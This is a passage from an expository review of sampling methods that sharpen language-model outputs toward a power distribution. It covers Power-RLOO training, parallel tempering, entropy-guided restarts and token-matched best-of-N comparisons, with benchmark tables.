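|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 | 26.5 |

On the maths test, the variant with copying achieved 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. On the science questions, this variant did worse than low-temperature sampling with all three models, while ordinary best-of-N slightly outperformed Power-SMC. Simple selection therefore explains most of sequential Monte Carlo's gain on maths, but the best form of selection depended on the task.

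### Whether the power distribution is a good target

A better sampler would help only if the power distribution itself favours correct answers. To test this separately, Talwar and colleagues trained a copy of each model to imitate the distribution. Their method, Power-RLOO, minimises the average of

ln q(x) − α·ln p(x),

where q is the trained copy, p is the original model, and the average is over answers that q writes. The minimum is the power distribution itself. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4, with 200 training steps at each stage.

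The results varied by model. The instruction-tuned Qwen model reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, its best results with any method in the comparison. According to the paper's text, best-of-N did better on GPQA, but the paper's table shows the opposite. Phi reached 43.6% on MATH500, 3 points lower than with Power-SMC. With the Qwen base model, training failed because the copy began to write extremely short answers.

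Short answers have an advantage because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. For example, a 500-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 95% has a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². A ten-token guess whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a total probability of about 0.001, roughly 130 million times as high. The power distribution with α = 4 increases that ratio to about 3 × 10³².

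An answer's probability is therefore a flawed score, like that of the reward model that gave nonsense high scores. Talwar and colleagues note that Power-SMC and best-of-N avoid the short answers because they never reach the power distribution. In their tests, training with weaker sharpening (α = 1.5) made the instruction-tuned Qwen model more likely to give at least one correct answer in many attempts, while training with stronger sharpening (α = 4) made it less likely.

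### Swapping answers between chains

Parallel tempering can help when acceptance rates are low. It runs several chains at once, each with a different α. Chains with a low α explore more because they move to less probable answers more readily, while chains with a high α stay closer to the most probable answers. Occasionally, the algorithm proposes swapping the current answers of two chains with neighbouring values of α. Unlike simulated annealing, which moves through its temperatures one after another, parallel tempering uses all of them throughout, so the searcher doesn't have to decide when to cool.

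Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, applied this method to the power distribution. If the freer chain holds the more probable answer, the chains always swap. If its answer is δ nats less probable, they swap with probability

exp(−(difference in α)·δ).

For a log-probability gap of 2 nats, chains with α = 1 and α = 4 would swap only 0.25% of the time. Adding chains at α = 1.6 and α = 2.5 makes the steps between α values smaller, so the chains at α = 1 and α = 1.6 would swap 30% of the time. A swap needs no further query because the chains have already computed both probabilities.

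Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found an error in Karan and Du's implementation. Once a revision shortened an answer, later revisions could not make it longer again. The acceptance rule did not correct for this, which biased the sampler towards short answers. In a two-token example, one-token answers should have made up two-thirds of the samples, but the faulty sampler eventually produced nothing longer than one token. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fixed this by letting every revision run to the full length allowed at that stage.

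They then compared parallel tempering with two controls that used the same amount of computation. One ran a single chain for longer, and the other ran the same set of chains without swaps. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | One longer chain | Chains without swaps | Parallel tempering |
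|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA | 55.8 | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.1 | 54.9 | not reported | 58.4 |

Chains with swapping did better than unlinked chains in all 12 comparisons, across two models, three tests, and both single answers and majority votes. The gains were often small. The 1.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B on AIME, for example, amounts to one problem out of 60. But the consistency of the gains is fairly good evidence that swapping contributed something beyond the extra chains.

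Running the four chains together took only 3% longer than running one for the same number of steps, but it used 3.7 times as much memory for stored intermediate results. Theodoropoulos and colleagues also tuned the α values until each pair of neighbouring chains swapped about equally often, which takes additional runs.

### Restarting where the model was uncertain

As with QAlign, random restarts rarely fall early enough to change an opening decision, so most revisions only rewrite details of the same method.

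Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (the same main title as Karan and Du's paper), restart more often where the model becomes less certain of the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability one half. The chance of restarting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of the rise in entropy there, so a rise of 1 nat makes a restart 16 times as likely as a rise of 0.5 nats. They use the rise instead of the entropy because uncertainty often stays high for several tokens after a decision. They correct the acceptance ratio for the unequal chances of restarting at each position.

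Zhou and colleagues tested whether these rises mark real decisions by rewriting maths solutions 16 times from each of several positions. On average, 63% of the final answers were distinct when they restarted at the largest rises, compared with 47% at the smallest.

They also prove an advantage for an idealised tree of solutions. If each solution contains k decisions, sampling the tree accurately takes a number of steps at most proportional to k. With random restarts, the number is at least proportional to the solution's length divided by the position of the first decision. For a 600-token solution with five decisions, the first at token 6, k is 5 and this ratio is 100.

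The proof doesn't resolve the problem of low acceptance, however, because it assumes that all solutions have similar weights in the power distribution. The bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with differences in weight. At α = 4, a difference of 5 nats between two solutions raises this factor to about 485 million, which makes the bound useless.

The new restarts gave higher average accuracy than random ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 73.1% to 79.0% on MATH500, but many of the other gains were less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues tested six combinations for statistical significance and found a significant advantage in two.

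*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy mainly to save time. Its sampler doesn't revise a block if the model was fairly certain throughout, which was true of 57% of blocks on HumanEval. In other blocks, it restarts just before an uncertain token and writes five candidate endings at once. If each candidate alone had a 20% chance of acceptance, using five would raise the chance of accepting one to 56%, but it would make no practical difference if each had a chance of 10⁻¹³.

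This sampler ran 3.5 to 12.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's method in the same software when its revisions were limited to the current block. On GPQA, choosing restart positions by entropy gave 38.4% accuracy in one setting, compared with 33.3% for random positions. Guo and colleagues report the best of four entropy thresholds for each test, so their main accuracy figures are optimistic. When they repeated the experiments with eight random seeds, the gain over Karan and Du's method was significant on MATH500, but the two methods performed about equally on HumanEval and GPQA. The sampler leaves out the correction for unequal restart chances, so it only approximates the power distribution.

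### Best-of-N with the same number of tokens

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison with independent draws. For each question, they counted every token their sampler generated, including rejected revisions. They then drew independent answers until these had used at least as many tokens, and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Their sampler was more accurate than this best-of-N method with ordinary sampling in all six combinations of model and test. It was also more accurate than low-temperature best-of-N in five, losing only with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval. This is good evidence that revising an answer can use a fixed token budget better than drawing new ones, at least when the revisions start at well-chosen points.

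That comparison did not include best-of-N with copying, which had nearly matched sequential Monte Carlo on maths. The main equal-compute tests of parallel tempering compared it only with other chains, not with best-of-N. Guo and colleagues took their best-of-N results from another paper, which used 32 answers per question, however many tokens their own sampler needed.

None of the main accuracy comparisons in the five papers included an elitist version of the same search with the same restarts and number of tokens, so they don't show whether accepting worse candidates contributed to the gains.
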